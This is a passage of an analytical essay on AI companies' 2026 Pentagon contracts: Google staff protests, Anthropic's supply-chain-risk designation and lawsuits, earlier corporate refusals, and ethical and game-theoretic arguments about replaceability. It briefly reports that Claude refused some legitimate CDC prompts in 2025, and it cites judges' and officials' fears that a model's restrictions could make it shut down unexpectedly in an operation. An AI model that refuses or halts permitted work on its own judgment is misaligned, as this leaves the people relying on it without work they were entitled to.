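Employees at Google had even less success. On Monday 27 April, more than 560 of them published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Information reported the next day that Google had signed the contract. Gizmodo's *Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash* reported more than 600 signatures, including those of directors and vice presidents. A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud" to support national security, mentioning logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of infrastructure, and added that Google still thought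 nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

Signatures later reached about 1,000. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its terms "shameful", but Google kept the contract.

People inside and outside the company gave Nolan several reasons why this protest failed where the one over Maven had succeeded:

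- **Layoffs.** Workers who fear for their jobs are less willing to confront their employer, and a DeepMind researcher said that automation was making it harder still.
- **Fewer places to organise.** A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.
- **Secrecy.** The researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract, or even about the letter, because Google had never announced the deal internally.
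- **Competitors had already signed.** Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms, while Anthropic's exclusion had made refusal look dangerous.

Google had also set a precedent for punishing protesters in April 2024, when it fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that it shares with Amazon.

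Layoffs, closed forums and secrecy probably help to explain why so few people signed. The share of employees who signed fell from around 3.5 percent to about 0.5 percent, even counting the later signatures, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 190,000 by the end of 2025. The competitors' contracts probably help to explain why Google could ignore those who did sign. In 2018, an engineer who wanted to leave in protest could choose from many AI employers without such a contract. In 2026, most of the obvious alternatives had signed something similar, although Anthropic had not.

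The 2026 protest also asked more of Google than the 2018 one. Google could satisfy its staff in 2018 by letting one small contract expire, but in 2026 it would have had to give up classified work with the Pentagon just as its main competitors were taking on such work. For that reason, even a workforce as united as that of 2018 might have lost in 2026.

### What outsiders can infer about motive

Companies rarely publish the discussions behind such decisions, so outsiders must infer their motives from their actions. The payments were small, so it is unlikely that OpenAI and Google signed in 2026 because they needed the Pentagon's money that year. They may still have signed for commercial reasons, since the prospect of a much larger government market, or the fear of losing it to a competitor, could matter more than any current contract.

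The most informative cases are those in which a company acts against its apparent financial interest. Anthropic gave up existing contracts and a fast-growing market to keep its two exceptions, which is good evidence that it cared about something other than immediate revenue. It may have acted on principle, to keep researchers who had joined because of its reputation for safety, or in the mistaken belief that the Pentagon would back down. These reasons are compatible, and the executives themselves may not know how much each one mattered.

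Anthropic's legal structure does not settle the matter either. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure makes it easier for directors to defend turning down profitable work, but they could also use it to defend accepting the work, by arguing that humanity benefits if democracies have the best AI.

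Google's record is easier to interpret because the company changed direction twice. It decided to leave Maven only after the protest, and leaked emails show that managers had been hoping to expand the work, so principle alone seems a poor explanation for its withdrawal. Google then dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, when its staff had much less power. Hassabis and Manyika's explanation, that global competition in AI had changed, may also be sincere. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's limits if it adopts them under pressure from staff and drops them when that pressure fades.

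At Palantir, belief and profit both favor working with governments, so we can't tell from its conduct which came first. The CIA's venture capital fund was an early investor, and people who thought intelligence work was wrong are unlikely to have founded or joined such a company. Karp may believe what he writes about a moral debt, and the half of Palantir's revenue that comes from governments could as easily be a result of that belief as a cause of it.

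A mixed motive doesn't make a justified programme wrong. A company that translates a foreign spy agency's messages purely for money still helps to prevent attacks. Motive matters more when the public has to take the company's word, for example on how useful a classified programme is or how carefully the company considered the harm. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, even if they are honest, because nobody else can tell whether the interest affected them. Companies can't step aside from decisions about their own products, so the more a company stands to gain from a programme, including later contracts and influence, the more it needs evidence from someone who doesn't.

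## What happens to a company that refuses?

After Anthropic declined a sale to the government in February 2026, the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and every company that supplies the military. In theory, a company that declines to sell something to the government should lose only the sale, unlike one that disobeys a court order, which can expect a judge to fine it.

### From the January directive to the March designation

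Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, among other things. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a wider deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of the lawsuits that followed.

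On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, kept exchanging drafts by email. Lin describes their messages as respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, and threatened it with one of two penalties:

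- He could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds.
- He could invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President make companies give priority to defence work, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions.

These threats were hard to reconcile, because one required Hegseth to argue that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. Invoking the Defense Production Act would also have forced Anthropic to make a sale it could otherwise decline. Hegseth never invoked it, so no court has decided whether the government can use it to remove an AI company's limits.

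Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help them do so.

Hegseth posted his own order just over an hour later. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred those firms from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

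Some agencies began to comply the same day. Staff at the State Department received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Pentagon produced its formal reasons afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

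### Two lawsuits over two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar risks from "any person". A company challenging an exclusion under the 2018 Act must petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Anthropic brought its other claims in Lin's court in San Francisco.

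| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under the 2010 law, and the orders that Trump and Hegseth posted | The designation under the 2018 Act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked all three | 8 April: three judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: the same judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon |
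| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. In her view, Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert sabotage, which does not include arguing openly about a contract. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company.

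She did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

The Washington judges were more reluctant to interfere. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 Act and the Constitution, and rejected the retaliation claim.

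Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and the Clearinghouse summary indicates that she disagreed with the majority about the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026) in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

The two courts' disagreement is limited because they were ruling on different measures. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, while the Washington judges were deciding only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. They do disagree about motive, since Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had caused the designation and the majority in Washington did not.

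The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's rulings leave civilian agencies free to buy it. This is why Michael could announce that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" after a judge had ruled otherwise, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported.

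As of late November 2026, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### Could a supplier's limits make an operation fail?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither. It supplies a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. After that, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

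The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a future version of Claude. They told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Lin replied that this is true of any company's AI model, and that the government had no specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

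The Washington majority's broader worry was that a model's own restrictions could cause important operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". This could happen without anyone at Anthropic interfering, because training can make a model refuse a request. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Soldiers under fire couldn't wait for a fix the way public health researchers usually can.

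That is a good reason for the Pentagon to test models thoroughly, and to choose another supplier if it isn't satisfied. It is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, since OpenAI's contract also lets OpenAI keep its own safety stack. The two disputed contract terms also couldn't have shut anything down, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government's argument about authority is better. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the Pentagon. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks it should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

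As an example of such a veto, Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. If he remembered correctly, an officer might have had to phone a software company in the middle of an emergency, which no military would want. Anthropic could answer that offering exceptions loosens a limit, and that the Pentagon could avoid relying on Claude for those two uses. If neither side accepted the other's argument, the obvious solution was to end the contract, and Amodei had offered to help with that.

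### Could the Pentagon punish any supplier that disagrees?

Anthropic's petition for a rehearing focuses on what the ruling would mean for other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". If a company can be labelled a security risk for refusing a contract term, every supplier that negotiates with the Pentagon has to consider that possibility before refusing one.

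Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the court's majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

A defender of the ruling could reply that trust in the maker matters more with AI, because an army can take a truck apart to see how it works, but nobody can fully inspect an AI model. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But an official can always claim to have lost trust in someone, and the claim is very hard to disprove. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending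 a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the President would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

The Pentagon's conduct makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. Three days before Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, he considered forcing it to keep supplying Claude, and Michael kept trying to close a deal after calling the company "hostile". The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. Lin thought the government could have been doing both, making a public example of the company while quietly trying to get a contract.

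### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full ban would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

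The forecast Anthropic made for its lawsuit assumed that the full ban would remain in force, but Lin blocked most of the ban after four weeks. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast, so the ban clearly did not cripple the company. Lin warned against reading too much into growth after she intervened, since it doesn't show what would have happened without her intervention. A smaller company, or one with slower sales growth, might have given in long before a judge could help it.

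Some of the damage may continue even where Anthropic won. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep it out of every Pentagon project.

Anthropic kept its two limits by refusing, but nobody has shown that the refusal prevented any surveillance, and rivals quickly took over the work. The refusal did start a public argument about the limits.

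The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. According to news reports from about the same time, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### Did Qwest lose contracts for saying no?

Qwest, a telephone company, may have been punished for an earlier refusal, but the evidence is much thinner. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that Qwest had declined to give the NSA its customers' call records after the September 2001 attacks. Joseph Nacchio, then its chief executive, had asked whether the agency had a court order. His lawyer confirmed this and said Nacchio had concluded that handing over the records would be illegal.

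In court papers that became public in October 2007, Nacchio claimed that the NSA had made an improper request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks. He said he had refused, and that the agency had then denied Qwest a valuable contract.

He had a strong motive to say so, because earlier in 2007 a jury had convicted him of insider trading for selling about $52 million of Qwest shares when he knew the company was likely to miss its financial targets. He maintained that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall. The jury never heard this account because the judge restricted evidence about classified matters. The government also blacked out much of the published version. An appeals court reinstated his conviction in 2009, and he went to prison.

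The refusal is fairly well supported, since *USA Today* had its own sources for it. The evidence for the punishment is mostly Nacchio's word. Companies also lose contracts for ordinary reasons, so a lost bid soon after the meeting would not prove that the NSA retaliated. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, the President and the defence secretary announced the penalty and their reasons on social media.

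If the newspaper was right, Qwest at least kept its customers' records out of the NSA's collection for a time. It could refuse because the agency had asked without a court order.

### When a company refuses an order

In 2007 the government sent Yahoo surveillance directives under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo refused to comply, arguing that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The FISA court ordered it to obey in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and tried to put off complying during the appeal, so the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day and to double the fine every week.

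At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. It began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August.

The case was secret, so Yahoo could not tell its customers that it had challenged the government on their behalf. The review court published a version of its decision in January 2009 without naming the company, and the public learned that it was Yahoo only in 2013. Yahoo's loss also gave the government a precedent to use against other companies. But Yahoo did make the government defend the programme before judges, unlike the companies that obeyed without a challenge.

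Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, went further and closed. In the summer of 2013, the FBI obtained orders for Lavabit's private encryption keys while investigating one customer, whom the government later accidentally revealed to be Edward Snowden. Those keys protected everyone's connections to the service, so the FBI could have used them to read other customers' traffic.

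Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data on the one customer himself, but the FBI wanted it in real time and did not want to depend on him. When a judge ordered him to hand over the encryption keys, he printed them on 11 pages in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so after two days and shut down the service on 8 August.

Closing the service protected Levison's other customers from future monitoring, but it cost them their email accounts and him his business. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, largely because he had not raised his main legal arguments in time, so whether the government may demand encryption keys remained unsettled. A large company could hardly do the same. If Google had closed Gmail to protect its users from one order, it would have harmed far more people than the order did.

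Apple refused a court order in 2016 without paying a fine or closing any part of its business. In December 2015 a couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted to search an iPhone one of them had used. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection, so that the FBI could try every possible code.

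The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple had already given the FBI data from the attacker's online backups. It estimated that building a new tool would take six to ten people two to four weeks. It objected because criminals and other governments might eventually obtain the tool or demand the same help. It was easy to argue that searching one dead attacker's phone would be useful, so Apple's case depended on the danger to its other customers.

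The day before the main hearing in March, the government asked to postpone it because someone had offered another way into the phone. The FBI paid for that method, opened the phone and withdrew its case.

Apple therefore avoided writing the software, but the FBI still got into the phone, and no court decided in that case whether the government could force Apple to help. Apple could challenge the order openly, which secrecy rules had prevented Yahoo from doing. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of Apple but had no official power to impose one.

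Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple could argue their cases before a judge, and the fines that Yahoo and Lavabit faced would stop when they complied. Anthropic had neither protection when Trump and Hegseth posted their orders, even though it had only declined a sale. Government lawyers later argued that the government would have worried about Anthropic secretly altering its models whatever contract it had signed, which suggests that giving in might not have prevented the orders.

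Other companies can see this, and on Lepora and Goodin's account the pressure reduces their blame for agreeing, because they act less freely. A start-up that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause because a ban could ruin it has a real excuse, though that does not make the surveillance right. A company as large as Google has a much weaker excuse, because it can afford the lawyers and losing the contract would do it little harm.

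## Is it a good reason that a competitor would do the work anyway?

A company under pressure to accept a contract can tell itself that refusing would achieve nothing, because another supplier would take the work. Smith came close to this in 2018 when he wrote that the armed forces will adopt new technology anyway, and so did Walker when he pointed out that governments can already run open-source models. Written out, the argument is:

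1. If this company refuses, a competitor will do the same work about as soon and about as well.
2. Refusing would therefore make no difference to the people under surveillance.
3. A company has no reason to give up a contract if doing so makes no difference.

The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which another supplier would do the same work if one company refused. Replaceability is rarely complete, because a competitor may arrive late, do the job badly or agree to only part of it. The two best-documented cases are Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause.

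### Who took over Project Maven

Palantir took over the work on Maven after Google let its contract lapse, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google's withdrawal did not end the programme, and it may have passed the work to a keener supplier, since Palantir's leaders regard helping the military as a duty. Nobody knows whether the withdrawal slowed Maven down, because nobody can compare the programme with one in which Google stayed.

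The same programme later used Anthropic's technology. Palantir's Maven tools were using Claude on classified networks when the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon quickly found companies willing to replace Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" and signed a deal for classified systems by 23 February, four days before Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). One of Axios' sources said OpenAI was then "not close to getting a deal", though the Pentagon had revived the talks with new urgency.

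OpenAI signed the same week. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) appeared on the evening of 27 February, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) followed less than five hours later. By 1 May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

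Moving the work took much longer. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said installing a different model was simple. But each replacement had to pass security reviews, and staff had to learn its weaknesses. On 1 May some of the eight companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when their models would be available. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that Reflection had not yet publicly released a model.

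Hegseth had allowed six months for the handover. On 10 September, after more than six months, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir's Maven work had moved "months ago".

Even a competitor's public announcement is weak evidence that it is ready to do the work. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it was bringing ChatGPT to the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon approved the product on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

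These delays may not have interrupted the Pentagon's work, because it could keep using Claude during the handover, which Amodei had also offered to help with. His offer was responsible towards soldiers who relied on the product, but a company that helps its customer change suppliers removes much of the delay its refusal might have caused.

There is little public evidence on whether the new models are as good as Anthropic's Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But he led the effort to remove Claude, so he had reason to praise its replacements.

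### What the replacements did not cover

OpenAI's first agreement was more limited than a direct replacement would have been. It allowed deployment only through the cloud and excluded the Pentagon's own intelligence agencies, including the NSA. But Poulson found that OpenAI had an active contract at the time with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone had previously led both Cyber Command and the NSA.

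The NSA continued to want Anthropic's technology, though parts of the agency lost access to a later version of Mythos in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In August a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA presumably does not consider the models interchangeable if it wants all of them.

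Google's contract in April was broader in some ways than OpenAI's. It allowed "any lawful government purpose" and required Google to help change its safety settings at the government's request. Within two months of refusing, Anthropic had therefore become easier to replace.

None of this shows whether anyone has replaced Anthropic for the use it objected to most. The Pentagon has not said whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, a question Warren put to Hegseth in July.

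### How much harm can a refusal prevent?

Suppose that a surveillance programme would do 100 units of harm a year for five years with one company's help, or 500 units in total. If the company refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival takes over. The rival starts six months late, and its product is 90 percent as effective, so the programme does 90 units of harm a year. The expected harm is then:

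0.9 × 4.5 years × 90 units = 364.5 units

The refusal prevents 135.5 units, or about 27 percent of the harm.

| Why the harm falls | Units prevented |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance that nobody takes over | 50 |
| A six-month delay if a rival does | 45 |
| The rival's weaker product | 40.5 |
| Total | 135.5 |

So a company can be 90 percent sure that a rival would step in and still be wrong to conclude that refusing makes no difference. It would be nearly right if a rival were 99 percent certain to take over after one month with an equally good product, because refusing would then prevent less than 3 percent of the harm. The Pentagon's ordinary uses of Claude, such as summarising documents, may be closer to this case.

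The example assumes that a weaker product does less harm, which is often false in surveillance. A less accurate system may flag more innocent people. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that she worried about staff trusting a new model too much while still learning how it fails. In the example, refusing would increase the expected harm if the rival's product did more than about 123 units of harm a year.

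A company could then argue that it should take the work to keep it from someone more careless. This can be a good argument, but it is almost the opposite of saying that the company's choice makes no difference. The company would have to name a harm that it would prevent and its rival would not. OpenAI tried to do this in February, when it claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI. A company that accepts the same terms as everyone else has a much weaker case.

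### Replaceability also shrinks the benefits

If a rival would supply the same tool, the company's participation also adds little to national security. Suppose the programme in the example does 150 units of good a year as well as 100 units of harm.

| Over five years | Company accepts | Company refuses | Difference the company makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected good | 750 | 546.75 | 203.25 |
| Expected harm | 500 | 364.5 | 135.5 |

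Both differences are 27 percent of the original totals. The good is still one and a half times the harm, so the company has a reason to take part, but a much smaller one. If the programme did more harm than good, replaceability would reduce the company's reason to refuse but never turn it into a reason to accept.

An executive can't easily claim both that the country needs the company's technology and that any competitor could provide it. The more convincing the claim about competitors is, the less credit the company can take for protecting anyone.

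Replaceability makes the other consequences of refusing more important. A company might reasonably decide that preventing 135 units of harm is not worth a government ban that would destroy it, particularly if it does a lot of good elsewhere. But it should discount that good in the same way, because if competitors would replace its surveillance work, they might replace much of its medical research too.

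### Integrity and the excuse that someone else will

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that calculations like these leave something out. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. He is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, it will go to another chemist who would pursue the research more eagerly.

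If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams objected that this treats George as merely a means of producing outcomes. George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments on which he has built his life, and he is responsible for what he does in a way that he is not responsible for what the other chemist does. Williams argued that George would lose his integrity by taking the job.

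The example applies directly to an engineer whose manager asks her to work on a surveillance system. It applies less directly to a company, which has no life to build. But a company makes commitments, and people choose to work for it or buy from it partly because of them. A promise never to assist mass surveillance is worth very little if the company drops it whenever a rival might do the work instead.

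Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In another of his examples, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free the rest if a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. A company might likewise be right to join a programme it dislikes if doing so could prevent something terrible, though few surveillance contracts offer so clear a choice.

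Jonathan Glover, another English philosopher, gave more weight to consequences. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he examined a weapons scientist's use of the same excuse. Glover worried that people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, whatever the consequences, may care more about their own virtue than about the victims. But he also warned that people overlook the side effects of their actions, such as the example they set.

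Side effects like these depend on other people knowing about the refusal. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It told the government that it lacked the resources, but internal records showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. No other company could have followed Google's example, because Google had hidden its reason. Anthropic's public refusal hurt it far more, but it gave staff at rival companies a position to support.

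Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. Suppose a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry just as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Data brokers could likewise claim that none of them made a noticeable difference, if each sold only a little information about every resident and an agency combined it into profiles.

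In the bandits' case, every contribution adds something. But when one supplier is enough and several others are waiting, the work may not depend on any particular company. Kutz's principle fits that situation better, because he holds participants accountable for a joint wrong even if it would have happened without them.

### Why companies accept work they would rather refuse

Companies help create the competition they use as an excuse. The Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies at the same time to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Each company that agreed made the others easier to replace.

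A simple game shows how this can lead companies to cooperate when they would rather refuse. Two firms must each decide whether to help with a surveillance programme that neither likes. The numbers in each cell show what the outcome is worth to Firm A and Firm B, in that order.

| | Firm B refuses | Firm B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A accepts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

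If both companies refuse, the programme does not go ahead, and both keep the trust of their staff and customers. If only one accepts, it wins the whole contract, while the other loses the business without stopping the programme. If both accept, they share the money and the criticism.

Firm A does better by accepting whether Firm B accepts or refuses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Firm B refuses, and 1 instead of 0 if Firm B accepts. The same is true for Firm B, so both accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm can truthfully say that the other would have done the work, but the programme exists only because both acted on that excuse.

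Punishing refusal makes the trap worse. If the government imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that refuses, joint refusal is worth only 1 to each firm, the same as joint acceptance. With a larger penalty, the firms would prefer joint acceptance.

**A shared limit** can remove the trap if someone enforces it. Suppose accepting lowers a firm's payoff by 2, perhaps because of a fine or the loss of important staff. A firm that accepts alone now gets 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get if both refused. If both accept, each gets −1, so either would do better by refusing. Any reduction greater than 1 would have this effect.

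Repeated dealings might also help. A firm that accepts a contract its rival refuses gains 1 unit today, but if the rival responds by accepting every later contract too, the firm loses 2 units each time. If the contracts had no foreseeable end, a firm would do better to refuse as long as it valued each contract at least a third as much as the one before it. But a firm can respond only to what it can see, and the terms of classified contracts are mostly secret. In July, Warren was still asking whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms.

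The game only partly fits the events of February 2026. OpenAI said several other AI companies shared its red lines, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. Those terms could have become a weak shared limit. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, and nothing public suggests it would have preferred a joint refusal. Once one capable supplier is willing, the others can delay a programme or make it less effective, but they probably can't stop it.

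The Pentagon also has good reasons to make its suppliers replaceable. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", which would be true even if no company had ever objected to anything. But having many suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position. Warren cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that smaller competitors gained too, with AI start-ups suddenly taking calls from generals and wealthy investors.

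### Would a joint refusal be legal?

Agreeing with competitors to refuse a sale is riskier than refusing it alone, because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more, even though higher pay might have improved the defendants' representation.

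AI companies could answer that they were not trying to raise prices. They could also cite a 1982 case in which the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county who were demanding racial equality. But those residents were mostly customers, while the AI companies compete to sell to the same buyer. It is uncertain which precedents a court would follow. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is part of the executive branch, whose work the companies would be refusing.

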